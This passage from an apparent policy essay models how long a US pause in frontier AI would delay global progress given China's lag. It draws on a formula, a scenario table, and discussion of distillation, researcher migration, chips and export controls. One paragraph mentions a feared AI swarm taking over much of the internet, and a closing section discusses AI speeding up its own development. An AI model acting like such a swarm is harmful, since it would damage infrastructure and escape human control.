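The follower reaches the point where the leader stopped after L ÷ v months. If that is longer than the stop, nobody passes the old frontier, and the world loses the full T months of progress. Otherwise, the follower is vT − L months of progress beyond the old frontier when the stop ends. Without the stop, the leader would have been T months beyond it. The delay is the difference:

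delay = T − (vT − L) = L + (1 − v)T

With L = 4 and T = 12, the delay is 4 months if v = 1. The follower catches up in month four and then moves the frontier forward at the old pace. If v = 0.5, it catches up in month eight and makes only two months' progress after that, so the delay is 10 months.

This is the delay on the day the leader resumes. If v stays at 0.5, the returning leader is two months behind but twice as fast, so it retakes the lead after four months. By then the total delay has grown to 12 months. If v = 1, the delay stays at 4 months, and the former leader can regain the lead only by moving faster than before or copying the follower.

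The model also separates continuation from displacement. A follower that stays a constant L months behind the leader is already moving at v = 1, so in this simple case the displacement rate D equals v − 1. If the follower keeps that pace during the stop, D is 0, but the frontier is delayed by at most L months, however long the stop lasts. People moving abroad or foreign investment could push v above 1 and make D positive. If the follower had relied on copying the leader, v could fall below 1, making D negative.

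### How far Chinese models are behind

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that the research group Epoch found Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

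The table uses a gap of seven months.

| Length of American stop | Chinese pace v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6-month delay, US ahead by 4 | 6-month delay, US ahead by 1 | 5.5-month delay, China ahead by 0.5 |
| 12 months | 12-month delay, US ahead by 1 | 7-month delay, China ahead by 5 | 4-month delay, China ahead by 8 |
| 24 months | 19-month delay, China ahead by 5 | 7-month delay, China ahead by 17 | 1-month delay, China ahead by 23 |

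The United States gives up little in any column if it stops for six months. The outcome of a two-year stop depends almost entirely on v. At v = 1, extending a stop from one year to two adds no further delay but leaves the United States 17 months behind instead of five.

Most current proposals would slow companies down rather than stop them. If new rules cut the American pace by a quarter and China kept its own, China would need 28 months to close a seven-month gap. If China's pace also fell by 15%, because its companies had less to copy, it would need nearly six years. The blogger mtslive, in *America First*, asks on similar grounds whether the United States could pace AI alone, since the supposed need for an agreement depends on the claim that China would otherwise overtake it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good.

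### What would speed China up or slow it down

Chinese companies learn a good deal from American ones. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Chinese companies can also read American research, buy training data once it gets cheaper, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

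IFP tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies catch up. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated that distillation closes half of that lead, or 6.5 months, based on a calibration against a few known experiments. This roughly explains the gap that Epoch observed.

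These figures imply a longer delay than v = 1 does. During an American stop, Chinese companies could reach the frozen frontier by copying, but they would not have enough computing power to go beyond it until about 13 months after the stop began. A 12-month stop would therefore delay the frontier by the full 12 months, and a 24-month stop would delay it by about 13 months, as if v had averaged 0.75 over the two years.

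The estimate assumes that Chinese computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. The wait would be shorter if American cloud companies rented their idle chips to Chinese customers. Chinese companies might also find ways to do more with fewer chips. ChinaTalk doubts that this would close the gap, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find such methods at least as fast.

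American companies are already trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Developers can still see the steps a model takes when it writes and tests code, even if its reasoning is hidden. In February Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges between Chinese companies and its models, roughly 13 million of them from a MiniMax campaign that focused on coding. If the new measures work, the American lead should grow before any stop. A stop would then slow Chinese companies less, because they would already have lost most of what they used to copy.

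Stopping AI development in the United States could speed it up in China if researchers moved there. Chinese-born researchers made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to Qian. But in a study of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there six years later. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and have too few chips for researchers to test many ideas. Qian concludes that too few researchers would move during a slowdown to make a difference.

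That evidence is easy to overstate because it comes from years when American companies were working at the frontier, which is a reason to stay. A short stop with full salaries and plenty of safety research might lose few people, but a long one could lose many more.

### Importing AI, moving laboratories and finding other funders

Germany could import electricity as soon as it closed a reactor, and Americans could buy foreign AI services just as quickly. At first they would have little reason to, because existing American models would still be better than Chinese ones. With a seven-month gap and v = 1, the American models would stay ahead for seven months. ChinaTalk also argues that revenue lost by American companies wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones.

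The comparison with electricity also fails because a foreign power station has to burn more fuel for each extra unit it exports, whereas a company can sell a finished model to new customers without training another one. Imports would therefore increase foreign training only indirectly, by giving companies more money and more reason to invest. The United States could reduce this effect by refusing foreign models that exceed the limits it sets for domestic ones, much as the EU's carbon charge covers imported steel. That would protect its own market, but customers elsewhere could still buy those models.

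The German drug companies are a better guide to what AI laboratories might do. Little of the work they moved abroad came back. An AI company can copy its software to another country far faster than Hoechst could build an insulin plant, but it also needs thousands of advanced chips, a large electricity supply and permission to use them there. Even where all of these are available, building a data centre takes too long to be worthwhile for a six-month stop.

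Moving abroad wouldn't help a company if the law also covered the AI training it did there. AI Impacts points out that American courts tried Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, even though he had moved himself and his business to the Bahamas. But such a law couldn't stop a foreign company from hiring American companies' former staff, and it would be harder to enforce in a country that wanted to host the American companies.

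Replacement funding matters less for AI than it did for American stem-cell research, where the government had limited only its own money. Private investors already pay for most frontier AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News. Cutting public research grants would hardly slow such companies. A legal limit on training AI models would be closer to Germany's ban on making new stem-cell lines. A foreign government could offer money, but in China the shortage of chips limits AI development more than funding does.

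The American supersonic airliner shows that a rival's project is not always worth having. Its supporters expected Concorde to take a large market that never existed. Some expensive future AI models might likewise earn less than they cost. But AI companies already have paying customers, while Concorde had not yet carried a passenger when Congress voted. Opponents of a slowdown therefore have better evidence of demand than the airliner's supporters did, though they have no comparable evidence that the winner of an AI race could control the result.

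### Military value and the supply of chips

Rivals are more likely to keep developing a technology that has military value. A government that wants AI for its armed forces may pay for it even if customers won't, as Britain and France paid for Concorde partly for prestige. Soybeans and stem cells offered no military advantage, so the historical cases probably understate how hard a rival would try to develop AI. Maas's cases of abandoned weapons are more relevant, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them, as AI Impacts acknowledges.

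The supply of chips may make AI development harder to move abroad than the technologies in these cases. A few companies in the United States and allied countries dominate several stages of making advanced AI chips. Germany had no similar way to stop France from running reactors, and Europe could not have kept GM seed from Brazilian farmers. Qian argues that China's abundant electricity can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory.

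The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both of the University of California, Berkeley, want to use this bottleneck for a much longer pause. In an interview with Nautilus, they described a plan to stop producing chips that can train new models. Factories would instead make chips designed only to run existing models, and frontier training might stop for about ten years. People could keep using AI, so they would lose much less than if it were shut down. The plan would need cooperation from the other countries in the supply chain and a way to deal with the training chips already in use.

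Export controls would keep v low and might widen the gap. They would also reinforce the belief, already expressed by the experts in the *Global Times*, that Americans want to slow down only while they are winning. That would make imitation, which put D below zero for some carbon prices, less likely. The United States may have to choose between making China less able to continue and making it more willing to stop.

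### Speed, shared danger and AI that builds AI

Most of the earlier cases developed over years or decades, which gave companies time to build factories and foreign farmers time to adopt new seed. A one-year AI stop would probably end before much work had moved abroad. But the gap between countries in AI is also measured in months, so a stop too short to drive companies abroad could still let a rival take the lead.

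The harms of AI may also be harder to keep out. England avoided fracking tremors at home regardless of what happened in Texas, but a country that stops training AI could still be attacked over the internet by someone else's AI. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An American stop helps against this danger only if the extra months reduce the risk by more than another country taking the lead increases it.

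Suppose safety research during a seven-month delay would cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 8%. The stop is then worthwhile only if a Chinese lead would raise that chance by less than two percentage points. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that China would push the frontier far on its own. If that is right, a Chinese lead would be less of a concern.

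AI may speed up its own development, which none of the earlier technologies, such as reactors, did. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. The model uses a constant pace of development, so it leaves out this feedback, which could make losing the lead much more damaging.

For example, suppose the United States stops for 24 months, the gap is seven months, v = 1, and progress doubles in speed once a country gets six months beyond the old frontier. China reaches the old frontier in month 7 and the faster phase in month 13. By month 24 it is 28 months of ordinary progress ahead of the United States, compared with 17 if progress had not sped up. The world still reaches each level of AI only seven months late, but the United States has much more catching up to do.

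The feedback would also make the timing of a stop more important. If the Americans had already reached the faster phase, the same seven-month gap would represent more than seven months of progress at the old pace, so Chinese companies still working at that pace would take longer to close it. But the Americans would have less time to notice a problem before their systems became much more capable. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is meant to address this feedback by giving people time to study each new model before using it to build the next.
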